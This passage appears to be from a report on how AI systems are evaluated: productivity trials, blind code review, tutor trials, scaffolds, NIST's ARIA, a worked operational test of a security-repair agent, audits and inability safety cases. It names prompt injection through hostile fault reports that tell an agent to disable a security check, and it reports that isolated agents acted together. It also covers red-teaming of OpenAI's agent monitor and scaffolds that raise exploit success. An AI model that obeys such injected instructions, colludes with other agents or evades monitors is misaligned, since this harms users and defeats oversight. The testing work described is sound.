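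Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the trial. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the change in working time:

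S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

In the trial, programmers took an estimated 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The raw averages gave a larger slowdown of 34%. The tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, according to the programmers' forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for this.

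Screen recordings and interviews suggested several causes. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew many things that nobody had written down. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers found evidence for five of the 21 causes they considered but had too few tasks to say how much each contributed. They warned against applying the result to new projects or to programmers working with unfamiliar code.

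The trial is good evidence about whether AI helped these programmers, because each of them did some tasks with it and some without. But the models did not attempt the same tasks alone, so the trial can't show how much of the disappointing result came from the models' weaknesses on large projects and how much from the way the programmers used them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that the new programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

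METR considers these figures very weak evidence, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

Suppose that AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and saves nothing on the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves 25% overall. But if the programmer holds back the tasks that AI speeds up and submits only the others, the trial will measure no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this concern in METR's data. The estimated saving was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten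 substantially.

METR thinks programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, and later evidence supports this. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

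That assumption may not hold everywhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes data on 22,000 programmers collected up to May 2026. Individuals were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. The data are observational, so AI may not have caused all of these changes. An organization that counted only lines of code would have missed the increases in review time, bugs and incidents.

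### The same code under two standards

Programmers who maintain a project may reject code that passes all of the project's tests. To measure how often this happens, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

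Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a score of 100% would mean the agents' changes were accepted as often as the human-written ones.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated score. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not solve the problem.

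Both standards applied to the same code, so the gap comes entirely from the scoring, not from the model, the scaffold or a user's skill. The automated tests resemble a specification, while the maintainers were closer to judging whether the code would be useful to the project.

The comparison disadvantaged the agents in one way, since they had a single attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments as a human programmer would. METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers also made acceptance easier by ignoring the usual requirement that a change come with its own tests. The gap seemed to be growing over time, but this trend largely disappeared when METR counted only the models that were the best at the time of their release.

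OpenAI has pointed out that automated tests in such benchmarks may also be too strict, accepting only one particular solution and rejecting others that work. METR checked for this by having maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only one of 27 problems.

Reviewers in ordinary work usually know whether AI wrote the code, and this can affect how strictly they judge it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed programmers on how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For changes that tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written code than human-written code, and 21 were more willing. METR's blind review excluded this effect, so acceptance rates in practice might be lower than the ones it measured.

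### Three trials of AI tutors

AI tutors had quite different effects on students in three trials reported in 2026. The table shows these effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out students' results are.

| Place | How students used the tutor | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons that their teachers planned and led | +0.26 in mathematics after eight weeks |
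| Tennessee | When they chose to ask it for help during online practice | +0.06 to +0.08 in mathematics over a school year |
| A US university | As part of their courses | −0.37 in final grades |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial, which involved 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. The researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that asks students questions instead of simply giving answers. They asked the teachers in those classrooms to use it in half of their mathematics lessons. The students worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro after that.

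The gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. It is an average over everyone in the chosen classrooms, including students who hardly used the tutor, and its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. An outside organization wrote and gave the tests, which is reassuring because Google was evaluating its own product. But some students were missing from the results. The AEA RCT Registry, where the researchers registered their plan in advance, lists 1,637 students at the final test.

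Gemini may not have caused all of the improvement. In the classrooms that used it, teachers introduced each topic, set students to work in pairs, led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in the other classrooms received the same training but taught as usual. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of Gemini, the new lesson format and the tablets or computers. A third group with the same lesson format but no AI would have shown how much Gemini added.

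In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that runs on OpenAI's technology and comes with Khan Academy's online lessons. They randomly assigned low-performing students in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use the lessons and the tutor during daily remedial sessions over two school years. The gains were small, and *One Click Away* likens them to those from Khan Academy without AI, which suggests that the tutor itself added little. Students seldom used the tutor, and when they did, they rarely discussed mathematics in any depth.

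Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool was ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way." A test of the tutor's answers could not have revealed this, because it would not have measured whether students asked for help.

Having an adult encourage students does not always get them to use an AI tutor much. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which elementary students were given an AI reading tutor to use either alone or with a person who encouraged them. Nearly half of those working alone never used it. Encouragement raised average use by one to four minutes a week, but use remained low. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers built the tutor into their lessons, and 69% of students used it for at least 12 hours.

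The university trial suggests that access to AI can also do harm. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors and found lower grades where students had the tutor. Students may have learned less because they relied on it too much, but the lower grades alone don't establish that.

The tutors, the students' ages and the measures of success all differed, so these trials cannot show which of the three tools was best. They do show that "an AI tutor works" is too broad a claim to test, because it leaves out how students will use the tutor.

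### When an agent does better than its model

Most of the differences so far have made the system in use look worse, but a scaffold can also give an agent abilities that its model lacks when tested alone.

In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the same 300 software problems in three setups and scored every solution with the same automated tests. When the model received some relevant files and wrote a solution in one go, it solved 2.7% of the problems. With a scaffold that let it run ordinary computer commands and see the results, it solved 11%. With commands designed for a language model, such as an editor that rejected edits with obvious errors, it solved 18%.

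The model stayed the same and no human user was involved, so the improvement came from how the system was assembled. An evaluator who tested only the first version would have seen the model solve less than a sixth as many of these problems as it could with a good scaffold. Newer models solve far more of these problems, and a given scaffold may matter less or more for them, so the size of the improvement applies only to models of that time.

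Building a model into a larger system can also improve something other than accuracy. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, tested AI on 304 difficult published medical cases. The AI started with a short description and had to ask questions and order tests, each at a price, before giving a diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 model did this alone and with a scaffold called MAI-DxO, which prompted it to play a panel of doctors debating what to do next.

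| Arrangement | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, one panel | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel was barely more accurate than the model alone but cost about 70% less. Combining several panels eliminated most of that saving but raised accuracy by about seven points. An evaluator who recorded only accuracy would have seen almost no reason to use a single panel.

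These results do not conflict with those of the Oxford trial. In Microsoft's experiment, another AI model supplied the facts of the case whenever the system asked, whereas in Oxford they came from ordinary people, who did not know which facts mattered. MAI-DxO's questions might help with real patients, but Microsoft's experiment did not test that.

Assembling AI models into a system can also produce unwanted behavior. In August 2026, METR reported that many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had acted together.

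### NIST's ARIA program

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops methods of measurement, has tried to compare several kinds of AI test within one program. It is called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe three levels:

- In model testing, evaluators use a fixed set of prompts to confirm that an application does what its developer claims.
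- In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules.
- In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose of their own.

Despite its name, ARIA's model testing covers the complete application rather than the model alone. The levels therefore differ in the prompts and the people, but not in how the system is assembled.

In the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), five organizations submitted seven applications. Each application did at least one of three harmless tasks, and each task represented a more serious risk. One was to discuss a television series without giving away later episodes, which represented protecting dangerous or private information. The others were to plan meals around a person's dietary needs and to plan a trip without inventing facts.

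NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where a higher score means more risk. NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but each application's scores can be compared across the levels. The last column is recalculated from NIST's detailed scores.

| Task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testing, using only the model-testing questions |
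|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| Television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

The travel and television applications looked riskier in the field than in model testing, while the meal planner looked much safer. But the published scores do not all measure the same thing. In model testing, trained annotators answered five questions about each conversation. In field testing, they answered two more questions, and the score also included users' answers to a questionnaire.

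The recalculation averages only the five questions that the two levels share. The television application's score then rises by 0.59 instead of 2.00 between model and field testing, so about 70% of the apparent increase came from scoring the two levels on different questions. The travel application's rise shrinks only from 1.64 to 1.41.

The choice of prompts may explain the meal planner's result. Model testing used only eight prompts for the planner, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Evaluators asked for versions for a vegetarian, for someone with celiac disease and for someone with a nut allergy. They also asked for a recipe that was "the more raw, the better." Most people planning a meal would probably ask for something easier, so a test without real users can be harder than actual use. The Predator's test similarly included missions that commanders later avoided.

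The pilot was mainly a trial of the method, and its published scores have no margins of error. NIST has since issued a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, in September 2026 according to its list of publications. In August, NIST (2026) had asked for public comments on a broader draft framework called TEVV-Athlon.

### Designs that can tell the effects apart

The effects of scoring are the easiest to isolate, because evaluators can apply two standards to the same output, as METR did with code. They can do this years later if the records still exist. The effects of users and assembly are harder to separate after the fact, because a different user or scaffold leads to a different series of actions.

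To separate those, researchers can vary each one independently and assign people to the combinations at random. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports such an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district as the Khanmigo trial. The researchers varied whether students had AI help while practicing mathematics and, separately, whether they had to master each topic before moving on. Students with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered more of them correctly. The researchers could attribute this to the AI because students with and without it used the same software and followed the same mix of rules for moving on.

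Varying one thing at a time may not be enough, because a scaffold that helps one group of users may do little for another. Suppose that evaluators test a model and an agent built from it, each with specialists and with typical users, and find these invented success rates:

| | Specialists | Typical users |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60% | 50% |
| Agent | 90% | 55% |

The scaffold adds 30 points for specialists but only five for typical users, perhaps because typical users don't know what to ask the agent to do. An evaluator who tested only the model with specialists and the agent with typical users would see a drop from 60% to 55% and might conclude that the scaffold hurt performance. One who tested the agent only with specialists would greatly overestimate how well it performs in ordinary use. Evaluators need to test all four combinations to see how much the scaffold adds and who can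 benefit from it.

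## What an operational test of an AI agent would involve

Suppose a company that sells accounting software wants an AI agent to repair security faults in its programs. The agent reads a report of a fault, finds the code responsible, writes a repair and tests it. A programmer then accepts, edits or rejects the change. The agent's developer has tried it on 200 known faults, and it repaired 190 (95%). The company's managers want to know how many faults their own staff will fix with it.

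The developer ran the complete agent, with its model, scaffold and tools, but the test was still developmental because its conditions differed from real use. Each fault came with a clear and honest report, no programmer took part, and an automated check decided whether the repair had worked. The Army's check of the finished Sergeant York against its specifications was developmental for the same reason. A benchmark becomes more operational as its tasks, users and scoring become more realistic, and running it on a complete agent changes none of them.

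In an operational test, testers have to choose realistic conditions beforehand and score every result. Letting the staff try the agent for a month would not be enough. The people who volunteer for a trial are often the keenest users, attackers may not target the company that month, and the repairs that programmers accept may go unchecked.

### From weapon to agent

The table takes the elements of a weapon's operational test and gives a possible equivalent for the repair agent.

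| Element | Weapon | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test article | A weapon built like the ones users will receive, with its manuals and training | The exact model version, scaffold, tools, permissions and memory that staff will have |
| Mission | Tasks from the services' plans for fighting | Close real security faults in time, without breaking the product |
| Users | Trained but typical troops | The programmers who would be on duty, with the usual training |
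| Environment | The field, with supporting systems | The company's full code, with its ordinary deadlines and outages |
| Opponent | A force that chooses its own moves | A hired team that tries to mislead the agent |
| Measures | Effectiveness and suitability | Faults correctly closed, staff time, cost and time out of service |
| Scorer | An operational test agency | Security reviewers who did not build, sell or choose the agent |
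| Report | A plan and a report for each test | A plan fixed before the first run, and a report that accounts for every run |
| Retest | A follow-on test after a change | New runs when the agent, its users or the attackers change |

The test article is the hardest part of the test to define. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent built from it, and the deployed system, which also includes the human operators and their organization. They point out that an agent can change who makes decisions and who talks to whom. For example, the company's programmers may be used to calling the person who reported a fault. If the agent reads the reports instead, the programmers may stop calling, and the team could do worse even though the agent does its part well. The company should therefore test the agent together with the company's procedure for handling reports.

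The agent's version number may not be enough to identify it. The Department of Defense requires programs to report major changes in how a weapon is manufactured, so that testers can decide whether the changes affect the test. An AI developer can make a similar change by compressing a model to make it cheaper to run and still sell it under the same name.

The managers also need to define success before the test. They might require that the programmer and the agent close the fault within two working days, that a simple variation of the attack fails, that the rest of the product still works, and that the reviewers would accept the code. To keep the scoring fair, the reviewers could judge a mixture of repairs by the agent and by people without knowing which is which.

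To play the opponent, the company could hire a team to write hostile fault reports. A report might hide an instruction telling the agent to switch off a security check, a technique called prompt injection. The team should be able to change its methods after seeing how the agent responds, as real attackers would.

How much testing to do depends on what could go wrong. The Department of Defense asks testers to identify the functions that matter most to a mission and the threats to them, and to update this assessment when the design, environment or threats change. An agent that only suggests repairs needs less testing than one that can send them straight to customers.

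### A test with 64 runs

The company chooses eight programmers at random, four from its security team and four from its general staff. Each of them handles eight faults with the agent. Half of the fault reports are honest and half are hostile. The programmers handle half of each kind when they have little else to do, and the other half on top of a full day's work. This gives eight combinations of user, input and workload, with eight runs in each. The testers use a different fault for every run, put the runs in random order, and restore the agent's memory to the same starting point before each run.

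Suppose these are the numbers of successes out of eight:

| | Clean input, light workload | Clean input, heavy workload | Hostile input, light workload | Hostile input, heavy workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| General programmers | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

In total, the agent succeeded in 51 of 64 runs, or 80%. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 88%. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would do this badly less than once in 10,000 such tests, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

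The table shows that the gap came mostly from hostile inputs, which the developer had not tried. Programmers succeeded in 31 of 32 runs with clean inputs, in line with the developer's figure, and 12 of the 13 failures came with hostile inputs. The managers can use this more specific finding to decide what to fix.

The success rates for individual cells are much less certain than the overall rate. The two successes in eight in the worst cell are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 59%. With hostile inputs, specialists succeeded 13 times out of 16 and general programmers seven. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this big in either direction would still appear about 7% of the time.

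The testers made half of the inputs hostile to learn more about how the agent handles them, so the 80% also doesn't predict the success rate in an ordinary month. If one report in ten is hostile in practice, and the users and workloads are mixed as they were in the test, the expected success rate is 0.9 × 31/32 + 0.1 × 20/32, or about 93%. But attackers can choose their timing, and if they send hostile reports only when the general programmers are busy, the relevant estimate is the 25% in the worst cell.

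### Runs that are not independent

Each programmer handled eight faults, and a careless one may let several bad repairs through. Statisticians estimate how many independent runs would be as informative as the actual ones with the formula

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. ρ is 0 if they are no more similar than results from different people, and 1 if each person's runs all succeed or all fail.

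With n = 64, m = 8 and ρ = 0.2, the 64 runs give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 61% to 91%. It still excludes 95%, but the managers can be less sure that the agent will meet a requirement of, say, 70%. ρ is hard to estimate from only eight people, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Adding runs for the same programmers would help little. If each programmer handled 16 faults instead of eight, the effective number of runs would rise only from 27 to 32. Spreading the original 64 runs across 32 programmers, with two faults each, would raise the effective number to about 53 and give an interval of about 67% to 88%.

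Runs can also resemble each other because they use similar faults. All 64 runs used the same version of the agent, so these intervals don't apply to the next version.

### What else to record

Some failures do far more harm than others. Suppose the programmers caught nine of the 13 bad repairs and would have released the other four. The nine wasted some of the company's time, but the four could have left its customers open to attack. Testers should therefore record whether the user noticed each failure and whether the agent had reported that its repair worked.

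The testers should also measure how long the programmers spent on each fault, including time spent checking the agent's work, and what the agent cost to run. Their logs should show any action the agent took without permission, even when the repair was good. To assess suitability, they could record how often the agent was unavailable and how long the staff took to get it working again.

The results would be more useful with a comparison, in which the same programmers could repair other faults of similar difficulty without the agent, under the same eight conditions. If they repaired 60% of the faults without the agent, an 80% success rate with it might justify using it, even though 80% is well short of 95%. The managers should decide beforehand whether an improvement is enough or whether they need a particular level of performance, since the Army and the Pentagon's operational test office disagreed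 over this question about the Sergeant York.

Such a small test can reveal little about rare disasters. If the agent deleted no customer data in 64 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the deletion rate would still be about 4.6%, which would allow up to 46 such incidents a year at 1,000 repairs a year. The test also provides no direct evidence about other companies' code or about attackers who have months to study the agent. Programmers may check the agent's work less carefully once they are used to it, and a two-week test would probably miss this. The runs were not designed to measure the upper bound of the agent's abilities, such as whether it could break into a network if asked.

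### Testing something that keeps changing

A developer may replace an agent's model every few months and its scaffold every week, so test results can go out of date quickly. The company could ask the developer to keep the tested version available for a fixed period and give notice of any change. Testers could then run the old and new versions on the same faults, which takes fewer runs than two separate tests because both versions face the same difficulties. Suppose the new version fails on nine faults that the old one repaired and repairs one that the old one failed to repair. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

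An agent's memory can change how it behaves even when the developer changes nothing. Testers could copy the memories of agents that have been in use for one month and for six months, and test each copy on the same faults. This would show whether experience with the company's code has helped the agent or led to bad habits. New tools are easier to manage, because the company can keep a list of approved tools and permissions and require a test before adding to it.

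A general model also has too many uses to test them all. It may repair code for one company and answer customers' questions for another. Weapon testers partly avoid this problem when the military wants to field a system early, because they can use an operational assessment to judge it for one theater and one tailored use. The repair test would likewise support a claim about one agent doing one job. Every customer could still use the developer's developmental test results for the model, and companies with similar code and staff could share the cost of an operational test.

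The lack of a production line is a more serious obstacle. Congress can make a weapon wait at low-rate initial production because building the rest takes money and time, but a developer can give an agent to a million users in a day. The company could instead hold back permissions and test the agent before granting each one. The agent might start by suggesting repairs, then apply them to a test copy of the product, and later release minor ones by itself. A developer that runs the agent on its own computers can also withdraw it, unless it has published the model for anyone to download.

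A test before public release may also come too late, because developers use their own agents first. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing them just before release is therefore inadequate for managing their risks. For such risks, the test would have to come before the developer's own staff gave the agent wide access.

In other ways, agents are much easier to test than weapons. A run costs little compared with a missile, software can log every step, and testers can restart the agent from a saved point. If the agent obeyed a hidden instruction in a fault report, they can delete the instruction and run the agent 20 more times to see whether the failure goes away. Investigators of the American V-2 firings could not repeat a flight in this way, and they seldom found the cause of a failure.

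The test would still take a lot of the users' time. If each of the 64 runs takes a programmer two hours, the total is 128 hours. Testers could first use thousands of runs without people to find the conditions in which the agent does badly, then have the programmers test those. Simulated users cannot yet safely replace real ones, since in the Oxford medical trial they did not predict how real participants would do.

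### When to test again

Besides known changes, the Department of Defense treats worse performance in use as a reason for a follow-on test. This is especially useful for agents, because it applies even if nobody knows what has changed. The company could set its own triggers:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a compressed version of the old one | All 64 runs |
| A new tool or permission | Runs that use it, including attempts to make the agent misuse it |
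| A new group of users | Runs with those users, especially with hostile inputs |
| A new method of attack | The runs with hostile inputs |
| Memory beyond an agreed size | The same faults with the original memory and the current one |
| More failures in use than expected | Runs in the conditions where failures increased |

For the last trigger, the company needs to score some of the agent's ordinary work. Suppose reviewers check 40 randomly chosen repairs a month and order a new test if seven or more are bad. If the success rate is still 93%, they will order an unnecessary test in about 2% of months. If the rate has fallen to 80%, they will detect the drop in about 71% of months. A smaller drop could go unnoticed for much longer.

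Because no set of triggers will catch every important change, the evidence should also have an expiry date. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that an important change goes unnoticed. The chance that the test results still apply is then 81% after two months, 73% after three and 53% after six. A company that wanted this chance to stay above 70% would retest every three months. The 10% would be a guess at first, but the company could revise it after seeing how often retests gave different results.

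Richard and colleagues would make a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and that person needs to be able to act when the evidence expires. The agent could, for example, automatically go back to only suggesting repairs until it passes a new test. The company could then keep using the agent, and the managers would have a reason to arrange the test on time.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

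A company that buys an agent can choose who tests it, but outsiders mostly need a leading AI developer's permission to examine its unreleased models and internal records. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees received workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

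The following month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

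In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. Under the terms described there, METR could disclose that there were redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and share its highest-level conclusions about risk. These terms were better than those for a review that METR published two weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that they had seen only the company's internal risk report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The evaluators in the later assessment saw much more, but could show readers less of the evidence that mattered most to their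 conclusions.

The Pentagon's operational test office also keeps some of its evidence from the public, but Congress receives its full reports. The office is in a stronger position than METR in other ways too. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. If a weapon program dropped part of an approved operational test, the office's director could tell Congress that the test had been inadequate. The law gives the office its role, whereas METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies.

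METR's funding gives it an advantage over many defense testers, because it took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague had checked that person's work.

METR has published unfavorable findings under these arrangements. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

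None of these reviews was an operational test, because METR mainly examined reports, interviews and internal data. An exercise at OpenAI came closer, because it tested a system in real use against opponents who could choose their methods. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses affecting its working system, but METR has not verified this. Checking such repairs would be a normal purpose of a follow-on test for a weapon.

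More developers have now promised outside audits. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They set no date for the auditors to finish. Their minimum internal standards for safety controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start before there are agreed standards to apply.

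An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit is often a check of whether a company followed its stated procedures. It would produce evidence about how an agent performs in use only if the auditor could also run or require tests.

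Some researchers think auditors do not yet have enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that outsiders can clearly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. The repair test would meet part of this objection, because an auditor could rescore the recorded runs or repeat some of them. But defining a successful repair is much easier than defining resistance to human control and testing for it.

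## Can operational testing show that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability?

An agent that can repair security faults may also be able to exploit them. The developer of the repair agent in the worked test might therefore want to show, before releasing it, that nobody could use it to break into a company's network. The 64 runs provide almost no evidence about this, because nobody tried to use the agent that way.

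A developer could argue in a safety case that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) consider inability the simplest and best understood basis for an AI safety case. By inability they mean that the system can't do something even without safeguards.

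### From a model's failures to an agent's inability

In its simplest form, the argument has three steps:

1. A model failed a set of dangerous tasks.
2. An agent uses that model.
3. Therefore, the agent cannot do those tasks.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. The failures show only what the model did with the tools, prompts and number of tries that evaluators gave it. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nothing people could add to the model would make up for what it lacked.

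A new scaffold alone can make that assumption false. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, faults that let an attacker write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. With a scaffold from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The original 5% was therefore not an upper bound on what the model could do even on the benchmark, though neither result shows that it could attack real networks.

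Attackers are well placed to benefit from retries because they can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. In the earlier example, much depended on whether the agent could recognize a successful try.

Other models can also supply a capability that one model lacks. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which an attacker pairs a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that a model might also use models released later as tools, which no test before its own release could include.

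Skilled users matter for similar reasons. A security specialist can divide an attack into parts that the agent can handle, notice its mistakes and do the hardest step by hand. In the F-15 trials, pilots similarly gained a great deal from a new data link once they had worked out tactics for it.

### Why a representative test can mislead

An operational test of the complete agent would cover the scaffold and tools that users receive, but it would still mostly show what typical users can at least accomplish with the agent. Showing that the system lacks a dangerous capability requires an upper limit on what even the strongest plausible user could accomplish with the strongest plausible combination of model, scaffold and tools.

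Let p(u, a) be the probability that user u succeeds at a dangerous task with assembly a, meaning the model together with a particular scaffold, tools and any other models. If a₀ is the version that users receive, the two claims depend on different quantities:

Operational test: the average of p(u, a₀) over typical users

Inability claim: p(u, a) ≤ ε for every plausible user u and assembly a

Here ε is a probability small enough to ignore. The average can be tiny even when p(u, a) is large for a few users.

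Suppose that one user in 1,000 could get the agent to break into a network half the time, and nobody else could. Testers choose 300 users at random, and each tries once. There is an 86% chance that none succeeds. If none does, the testers could conclude with 95% confidence that the average success rate is below 1%, as in the earlier example with 299 failures. They would be right, because it is 0.05%. But if a million people used the agent, 1,000 of them could break into a network on half their attempts.

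Because the test would use a random sample of users, it would measure ordinary use accurately but give a misleading picture of the danger. Ten of the best attackers the developer could find would be a poor sample of the agent's users, but they would probably reveal more about the risk.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on an AI system's capabilities but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have gotten the best out of it. That seems right for claims about every possible assembly. For claims about particular attackers, Barnett and Thiergart require only that evaluators be better than those attackers at finding dangerous uses.

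### Two closer precedents in defense

Some operational tests already include people who try to do as much damage as they can. In an adversarial cyber assessment, a red team plays the enemy and attacks a military system while its usual defenders try to stop the attack. Developmental testers also look for cyber weaknesses, and the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) sets out procedures for doing so.

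Defense Department slides published by NDIA (2021), a defense industry association, give a reason for having both developmental and operational testing. Developmental test contracts had come to focus on getting a system authorized to operate, through work such as scanning for vulnerabilities. Red teams in operational tests then showed that authorized systems were still vulnerable, typically to low-level tactics.

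Evaluators of AI agents could choose their methods freely and change them after each failure, as a red team does. Their tests would then approximate what the strongest user could do much more closely than a fixed set of tasks does. But a red team's failure is much weaker evidence than its success, because the team has limited time, rules to follow and only its own members' skills. A better-funded attacker might succeed where it failed. A team that gets in with simple tactics also has little reason to try harder ones, so its result is little evidence of how the system would hold up against the best attackers.

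Estimates of what an enemy's weapons can do come closer to an upper bound. The Department of Defense requires testers to use the latest intelligence, and program managers to focus on emerging and projected threats. Managers must also have stand-ins for enemy weapons developed and accredited in time for testing. An analyst who estimates a missile's top speed can't assume that its crew will be typical, or that the enemy has already shown everything it can do.

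The analyst also has physics to work with. The most speed that a single-stage rocket can gain from its own motor is

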